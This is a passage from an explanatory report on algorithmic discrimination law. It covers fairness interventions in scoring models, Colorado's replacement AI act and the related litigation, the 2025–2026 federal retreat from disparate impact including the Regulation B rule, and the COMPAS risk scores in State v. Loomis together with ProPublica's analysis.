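**Choosing among models by measured impact**, as Upstart does, gives race a more direct part than dropping a useless input does, because race is a reason for the choice. The closest recent precedent concerns a selective public high school in Virginia that replaced its entrance exam with a system reserving places for top students from each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting. The ruling supports choosing a neutral rule while considering its racial effects, but one appeals court cannot settle the question for the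 country.

Under *Ricci*, it matters a great deal when a company compares models. A company that compares them on old records before it scores anyone is designing a test, while one that scores its current applicants, dislikes the racial mix of the interview list and switches to a different model is close to doing what New Haven did. The company's purpose also matters. Picking the model with the smallest gap among equally accurate ones is easier to defend than accepting worse predictions to reach a target impact ratio.

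**Using race in training only.** A developer can instruct the training procedure to reduce the gap directly. The procedure then looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)²

where λ sets how much the gap counts. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.200 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.04. If λ is 0, the first wins. If λ is 1, the totals are 0.2100 and 0.2046, so the second wins. The finished model never receives an applicant's race.

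A developer who trains both models and then picks the second has made the same trade, so it would be odd if the law allowed one method and banned the other. The methods do differ in practice, however. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, 2018) showed that methods like training with a penalty can teach a model to reward proxies for the disadvantaged group. In the paper's simulated hiring example, a model that was not given applicants' sex learned to favour long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. A rejected applicant could argue that such a model still classifies people by sex. Training with a penalty is therefore more open to legal challenge than choosing among ordinary models, particularly if the developer never checks which inputs gained weight.

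Setting group-specific cutoffs, such as passing Black applicants at a lower score, is by far the most legally vulnerable intervention, because two people with identical scores would receive different decisions based on race. Title VII bans the practice for employment tests, and SFFA makes it very hard for a public body to defend. It would probably also have violated SB 24-205 unless the diversity exemption applied, since a lower cutoff for one race is "differential treatment" of the other.

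Deborah Hellman, another law professor, defends a practice that falls between the last two. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that a model may sometimes use a protected characteristic to decide which other facts are informative. For example, the warehouse's model could ignore gaps in work history when scoring women, because those gaps did not predict quitting among women. This would make the scores more accurate, and every applicant would face the same standard for the job. But the model would need each applicant's sex as an input, and Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by sex has no exception for accuracy. Hellman and Kim both wrote before SFFA, and a court may now be less receptive to their arguments.

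The government's first argument is persuasive against group-specific cutoffs, but Colorado did not require those. A company could have met the duty of care by dropping weak inputs and comparing models before use. To win, the government would need a court to hold that these steps are also race discrimination. Such a ruling would threaten Title VII, which can require an employer to adopt a less discriminatory alternative and so to change a practice because of its racial effect.

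### The replacement law

No court has ruled on the claim that Colorado's 2024 AI law discriminated by seeking to prevent disparate impact. *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with duties of disclosure and review, which apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
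| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction and appeal | Account of the tool's role, correction and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, for the disclosure and review duties |

Colorado's new law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover only systems that make a decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). By having a recruiter read each application, Workday's customers could avoid California's rules more easily than Colorado's.

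Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

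The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also request review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". That right could have helped Mary Louis, whose landlord said it could not override her SafeRent Score. But deployers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants could argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable, because half an hour on each would take 5,000 hours.

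None of these duties reveals how a system treats a group. A rejected applicant may learn her score and confirm that her data are correct without learning whether older or Black applicants usually score lower. The 2024 law would not have given her those figures either, but it would have required the deployer to check for such differences.

### Who pays for discrimination

SB 26-189 leaves existing discrimination law in force and says that both developers and deployers may be liable under it. Courts must decide each party's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to, and only if the system materially influenced the decision.

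If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70 percent at fault, the developer's share is $70,000. Any contract term that makes the employer cover that share is void, and so is a term that shifts the employer's share to the developer. Both parties may still buy insurance. The ban on indemnities gives developers a reason to fix faulty products, because customers can't agree to pay the developer's share of the damages.

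It is less clear whether the act settles the dispute in *Mobley* over suing a vendor. The act says a developer "may be held liable" under state discrimination law, which suggests that it does. But it also says that it creates no new private right of action, so a vendor could argue that the applicant must still show that state discrimination law covers a company that is not her employer.

### The draft rules

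The act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. It requires a description of the decision but does not mention reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft filed in August, would add that requirement. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and could not just cite its "internal standards or policies". In one example, a tenant charged a double deposit must be told that she received a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. A deployer that cannot explain how its system influenced the decision would violate the law, which could be a serious problem for users of very complex models.

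Weiser's office issued a revised draft on October 6. It presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and is much better placed than the applicant to keep it. The presumption is also a reasonable starting point because Wilson, Caliskan and their colleagues found that people often follow biased recommendations.

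The Chamber's objection on data sources is stronger. The revised draft would require deployers to name each source and would presume that they know where their vendors' data came from. A small landlord may have no practical way to trace a data broker's suppliers. But an applicant who learns only that the data came from "public records" will struggle to correct a mistaken court record. EPIC, a privacy group, made the opposite criticism at the October 26 hearing, saying that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

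### What the court's order allows

The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date the duties begin. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and a federal court order already restricts the state more than that offer would.

On April 27, at the parties' joint request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, under SB 24-205 or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on any request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts the final rules to file that request. If he adopts them on December 31, the deadline will be January 28, 2027. As of mid-November, the docket showed no motion for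 a preliminary injunction.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as one not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording, as reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, is not limited to xAI. The restriction also depends on when a violation occurs, so unless the court changes the order, the state could never bring a case over a notice that a landlord fails to send in January. Nobody else could either, because only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties.

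The duties still begin on January 1. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026) describes that date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. The order also does not stop applicants from suing under ordinary discrimination law. Once enforcement is possible, it may be modest, because the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post. Until 2030, if the department thinks a violation can be fixed, it must also usually give the company 60 days to fix it.

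xAI may amend its complaint to attack the new act. Its free-speech and vagueness claims could survive in some form, aimed at the disclosure duties. The equal protection claim has lost both its targets, the duty of care and the diversity exemption, so to revive it the company or the Justice Department would have to challenge Colorado's underlying discrimination law.

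## The federal withdrawal from disparate impact, 2025 to 2026

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was part of the Trump administration's wider effort, under way since April 2025, to remove disparate impact from federal regulations and enforcement. A year earlier, federal agencies had been explaining how they would apply disparate impact to software.

In their joint statement of April 2024, the Justice Department and the other agencies warned about biased data, opaque models and developers who misjudge how customers will use a product. They also listed their earlier actions. The EEOC had published advice on how hiring software can cause a disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told lenders that they must give accurate, specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complex model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair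 and deceptive business practices, had banned a company from using facial recognition for surveillance.

The joint statement created no new law, so the next administration could abandon it without changing anyone's legal duties. Some of the work it described did not depend on disparate impact. Lenders, for example, must still explain refusals whether or not their models treat groups differently.

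### Executive Order 14281

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on April 23, 2025. It describes disparate impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" that applies in certain circumstances whenever groups have different outcomes. Trump argues that this liability pushes businesses into racial balancing and so violates equal protection, and the Justice Department later made a similar argument in Colorado.

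The order's description of the law is wrong, since defendants can justify a disparity. But the cost of a trial could still lead a business to drop a practice it could probably have defended.

The order also credits the Supreme Court with saying that the way to stop discriminating by race is to stop discriminating by race. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that line in 2007, in a part of his opinion that only three other justices joined. No majority of the Court has held that disparate impact liability is unconstitutional.

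The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs every agency to give low priority to enforcing that liability, including under Title VII. Agencies had 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits, and 90 days to review existing injunctions and court-approved settlements. The order also directs the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws.

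Under one provision, the Attorney General and the EEOC are to advise employers on opening jobs to people without a college education. Degree requirements raise much the same problem as the diploma rule in *Griggs*, but the administration wants employers to drop them voluntarily.

### Title VI and federally funded programmes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It covers most public schools, hospitals and transit systems, including the software they use to place pupils or prioritise patients. The Supreme Court reads the statute itself as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies extended the prohibition to disparate impact through regulations that barred recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect.

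In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, because Congress had not given them that right. Martha Sandoval had sued an Alabama state agency, which received federal grants, for giving the state's driving licence test only in English. The Court assumed that the Justice Department's regulation was valid. After the ruling, a person harmed by an unintentional disparity could complain to the funding agency, but only the agency could enforce the regulation.

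The President could therefore do more to Title VI than to the other laws. Title VI regulations need presidential approval, and the order revoked the approvals that Presidents Johnson and Nixon had given to the relevant parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations. In December 2025, the department deleted those parts without inviting public comment. The order also directed the Attorney General to start repealing or amending the disparate impact provisions in the Title VI regulations of the Departments of Transportation, Education, and Health and Human Services.

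### Employment and housing

Disparate impact is part of the Title VII statute, so the EEOC cannot repeal the test, but it can stop enforcing it. In September 2025, the commission decided to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact, and it has since moved to withdraw the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Workers must file a charge with the EEOC before suing. They can still sue after the commission closes the charge, but they lose the chance of a federal investigation and of a supporting brief like the one the EEOC filed for Derek Mobley.

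In housing, the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Plaintiffs could still sue under the Act after a repeal, but courts would have to settle the burdens of proof without the department's three-step test.

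### The change to Regulation B

The change in lending rules affects scoring models most directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and does not mention disparate impact. In 1977 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules under the act, stated in Regulation B that, according to the legislative history, Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. The official commentary later added that borrowers could use this test to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system.

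The CFPB took over Regulation B in 2011. On April 22, 2026, it published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB also deleted the sentence about scoring systems. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it is a proxy that the lender designed or applied with intent to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

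In the earlier lending example, model B was almost as accurate as the lender's model A and had a smaller racial gap in approvals. Under the old commentary, a borrower could argue that B met the lender's needs as well as A did. Under the new commentary, the lender may keep A even if it knows about B, and the borrower would have to prove that the lender kept A because A rejected more Black applicants.

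The new rule also leaves lenders unsure about testing. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their results. The CFPB declined to add that assurance, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, reads the response as a signal that lenders can continue. But elsewhere in the rule, the CFPB lists fair lending analyses among the ways disparate impact pushes lenders to consider race, which a cautious lender might take as a warning against testing.

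The rule also affects online advertising. Regulation B forbids lenders from discouraging applicants on the basis of a protected characteristic, and its commentary used to cover "acts or practices" as well as statements. The ban now covers only words and images, so it does not apply to a lender's choice of where to advertise. NCLC expects lenders to show their best offers online to some groups and steer others towards expensive loans. Deliberately excluding people by race may still be illegal, but people who never see an offer will find it hard to complain that they were excluded.

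The CFPB also barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special programmes that help underserved borrowers.

### What the credit act's wording supports

The CFPB justifies the new sentence by citing how the Supreme Court has read other discrimination laws. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Court compared neighbouring clauses of the age discrimination act. It read one, which forbids an employer to discriminate against a person because of age, as covering only intentional discrimination. It allowed disparate impact claims under the other, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. In the 2015 housing case, the Court likewise relied on the words "otherwise make unavailable", and the credit act contains no such phrase.

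Opponents answer that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe the barriers that Title VII forbids. This argument is weak because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in that opinion without any apparent distinction.

The opponents' best argument comes from section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids home lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race. Like the credit act, the section does not mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims.

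The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding. The Court cited a 1979 case about a school funding law in which a neighbouring clause did refer to effects. It also relied on an exemption for property appraisers, elsewhere in section 805, that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit act has no comparable clause or exemption. This is a fair reading of the Court's reasoning, though the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it first enacted section 805. The CFPB's position also has the odd result that a bank using the same model for mortgages and car loans could be liable for an unjustified racial disparity in the mortgages but not in the car loans, even though the two laws have very similar wording.

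The legislative history favours the rule's opponents. When Congress extended the credit act to race discrimination in 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB gives the report little weight because Congress enacted only the statute's text. Some commenters who supported the rule also objected that the report came two years after Congress wrote the disputed words. But Congress reenacted the whole act in 1976, so the committee was describing the law it was then considering.

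Opponents also point to a provision under which punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was. They infer that the act covers unintentional violations, including disparate impact. However, a lender can also violate the act by accidentally failing to send a required notice, so the provision makes sense even if the act doesn't cover disparate impact.

By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding. None closely analysed the text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of the two favourable rulings on other grounds. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the CFPB cannot settle the question by regulation.

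### The lawsuits

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies that test lending models challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, D.C. One company, BLDS, does statistical analyses for banks and others, and the other, SolasAI, develops software for finding and reducing discrimination in models. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, is among those representing the plaintiffs.

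The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and that the CFPB adopted it improperly. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, their procedural complaints include a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving, an inadequate analysis of costs and a failure to consult small businesses. The plaintiffs also claim that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to run the agency. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to hold that the act allows disparate impact claims and the Supreme Court to be much more sceptical. It suspects that the administration wanted a test case. A ruling on procedure alone would send the rule back to the CFPB without deciding what the act means.

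The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Briefing before Judge Beryl Howell runs until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in that state on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. By early December, neither court had decided whether the rule was valid.

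### What agencies can and cannot change

The best argument for the withdrawal is that Congress should decide where disparate impact applies. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 but has never written it expressly into Title VI or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If agencies added it to those laws, a later administration can remove it. People will still have a remedy for intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy. The CFPB adds that liability may discourage developers and lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. But both alternatives found in the Upstart review would have increased lending.

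The fourteen State Attorneys General answer that the protection is long established, with roots in the New Deal, and that no executive order or agency rule can rewrite a statute. Their argument is clearly right about Title VII, and it is right about the Fair Housing Act unless Congress amends the act or the Supreme Court reverses itself. It is much weaker for Title VI, because agencies wrote those disparate impact rules and can repeal them through the proper procedure. For the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether the argument holds depends on how the disputed text is read.

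| Field | Source of disparate impact law | Federal enforcement | Private suit | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Text of Title VII | EEOC has stopped pursuing these claims | Yes, after filing a charge | Many states allow claims |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court reads it | Low priority; repeal of the regulation proposed | Yes | Many states allow claims |
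| Other loans | Credit act, disputed | CFPB says the act does not allow claims | Possible, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | Some states allow claims |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI regulations | Justice Department has repealed its provisions | No, since *Sandoval* | A few states allow claims |

Losing federal enforcement matters more for algorithms than the table suggests, because CFPB examiners can inspect a lender's records without filing a lawsuit, while a rejected applicant would have to sue to see them. State attorneys general can do some of this enforcement, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, but many states are unlikely to try.

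### What claimants can still do about an algorithm

Job applicants can bring disparate impact cases, as Mobley is doing. Tenants can challenge a screening score under the Fair Housing Act, as Mary Louis did, and mortgage applicants can use the same statute. NCLC notes that the Act also covers second mortgages and home improvement loans.

People refused a car loan, personal loan or credit card are in a weaker position. They can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit act, but they may not get damages even if they win, because the act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. Lenders will probably use this defence for decisions made since July 2026. State law may help these borrowers more. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and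 NCLC also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strong laws.

Pupils, patients and benefit claimants have the fewest options if an algorithm causes an unintended racial disparity. They could not sue under the Title VI regulations even before 2025, and a complaint to a federal agency is now unlikely to help. Some can use state law, such as a 2003 Illinois statute that lets people sue state and local government bodies over methods with a racially discriminatory effect.

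Disabled people may have a stronger federal claim, because the parts of the Americans with Disabilities Act that cover employers and private businesses open to the public expressly refer to discriminatory effects. Appeals courts disagree about whether disabled people can bring disparate impact claims over public services and federally funded programmes. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, rejected such claims in 2019 under the disability law for federally funded programmes. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed one against a public college district in 2021.

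## Risk scores in sentencing: State v. Loomis

None of the disparate impact laws described so far lets a criminal defendant challenge a sentence. A defendant who objects to a risk score has to rely mainly on the Constitution, as Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin. The state's highest court ruled against him in July 2016, two months after journalists reported that COMPAS, the software that produced his score, was biased against Black defendants.

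### How the score reached the judge

A company then called Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Wisconsin's department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. The software uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score pretrial risk, the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one, each from one to ten. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the developer has said he did not design it for sentencing.

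In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to take the other charges into account.

The presentence report included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years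 in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

Horne later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned the score. Loomis therefore had to argue that considering the score at all violated due process.

### Three objections

Loomis objected first to the secrecy of the formula. Northpointe treats it as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weights each factor. Defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, and in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as his 12 earlier arrests,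 and argue that other facts made the score wrong.

That answer deals with errors in the inputs but not in the formula. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests without learning how much they raised his score, or whether they should have. The full questionnaire has 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, though the recidivism scores may not use them all. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether the defendant had a job. The court did not work through the *Mathews* factors, which would have required it to ask how much disclosure could reduce mistakes. Judges have been less tolerant of secret formulas in some benefit cases.

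The justices did not understand the formula either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurrence that they had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She thought the court "needed all the help it could get" and had dissented when it refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

The studies available to the court reached different conclusions about the accuracy of COMPAS. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same prison system found it reliable, although its general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70 and its violence score did not. New York found its accuracy satisfactory. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population.

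Loomis's second objection was that COMPAS assessed him by the behaviour of other people. The court agreed that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court said that sentencing someone on the score alone would raise due process problems, but that a judge who weighs it with other evidence has more information about the individual. This is the court's most convincing answer, because judges also generalise from groups when they treat a long record as a sign of danger. But a defence lawyer can't challenge undisclosed weights the way they can challenge a judge's stated reasoning.

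Loomis's third objection was that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Counting being male as a risk factor would have raised Loomis's score, while comparing him only with other men may have lowered it, since men tend to have worse records. Nobody in court could establish which account was right because the formula was secret.

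The court held that either use of sex was acceptable because it made predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his sex. Data from Broward County, Florida, give some support to the point about accuracy. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and 47.5 percent of women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. The high-risk label therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's.

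Accuracy alone does not make the practice lawful, however. The pension plan in *Manhart* used accurate averages for men and women, and Title VII still prohibited it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), despite statistics on young men's drinking, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Loomis cited *Craig* but did not bring an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court never decided the issue on which precedent helped him most.

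### The limits and the warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor when deciding on community supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

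These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score used for the permitted question of supervision can also settle the forbidden question of whether to imprison him. Horne had cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation, and the court accepted this because he said that the score only reinforced his view. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court can rarely tell the difference, because a judge who relied heavily on a score can still list the offender's record and the gravity of the crime.

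Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now state these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weights factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular adjustment as populations change;
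- its developer intended it for corrections decisions, not sentencing.

The court said that officials should update the list as new research appears.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested whether such warnings work. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases whose outcomes were known. The warnings changed the participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, according to Max Planck Law. The participants also did not get better at identifying who would reoffend. Simpler wording, and even information about the low accuracy of the predictions, made essentially no difference. The participants were laypeople deciding about bail. A judge who reads the same warnings every week might respond differently, though repetition could also make the warnings easier to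 ignore. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

The warnings are also vague. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about scores for minority offenders does not learn whether to lower a Black defendant's score, or by how much. Lowering it would also mean sentencing by race. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how relevant and reliable the tool was in each case. This would take more of their time, but would give an appeals court their reasoning to review.

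### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica produced the study behind the warning about minority offenders. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and two colleagues obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. To compare errors, they used data on 7,214 people and treated any score of five or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

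Four quantities describe the results for each group:

- The **base rate** (p) is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people labelled higher risk among those who do not reoffend.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people labelled low risk among those who do reoffend.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people who reoffend among those labelled higher risk.

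ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts from which these figures come:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

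Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who received it were rearrested, whatever their race. If anything, the label slightly understated the rearrest rate of Black defendants. Both sides calculated correctly from the same records, but ProPublica measured how the software had labelled people who were or were not later rearrested, while Northpointe measured how often people with a given label were rearrested.

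ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. It kept some people who had been rearrested even though it had followed them for less than two years, but dropped people followed for equally short periods who had not been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also distorted the positive predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so the racial gap in errors remains after the correction.

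### Why the two measures conflict

When base rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with a short formula. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of them high risk:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

Of all the people labelled high risk, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not. The number of false positives is therefore

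false positives = (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first term can differ, and it rises with the base rate. Suppose each group has 600 people, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
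|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 210 | 126 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| False positives | 140 | 84 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 420 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

A person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each.

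The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.20 without changing its PPV, but the group's false negative rate would then rise to 0.7, and the tool would miss most of the people in that group who went on to reoffend. The developer could instead use a different cutoff for each group, but the label would then mean something different for each. If a court used a tool with different cutoffs for different races, that would be an explicit racial classification and very hard to defend.

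In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score among people who reoffend is the same in each group, and the average score among people who do not reoffend is also the same in each group. A method can meet all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. The proof covers any way of assigning risk scores, including a judge's own estimates, so abolishing the software would not remove the conflict.

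### What the formula leaves open

On the Broward County figures, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but not all of it. If both groups had had the overall PPV of 0.61 and the overall FNR of 0.37, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent. The formula therefore does not show that COMPAS was as fair as it could have been, and a more accurate tool could have made fewer errors of both kinds. COMPAS ranked the risk of two defendants correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

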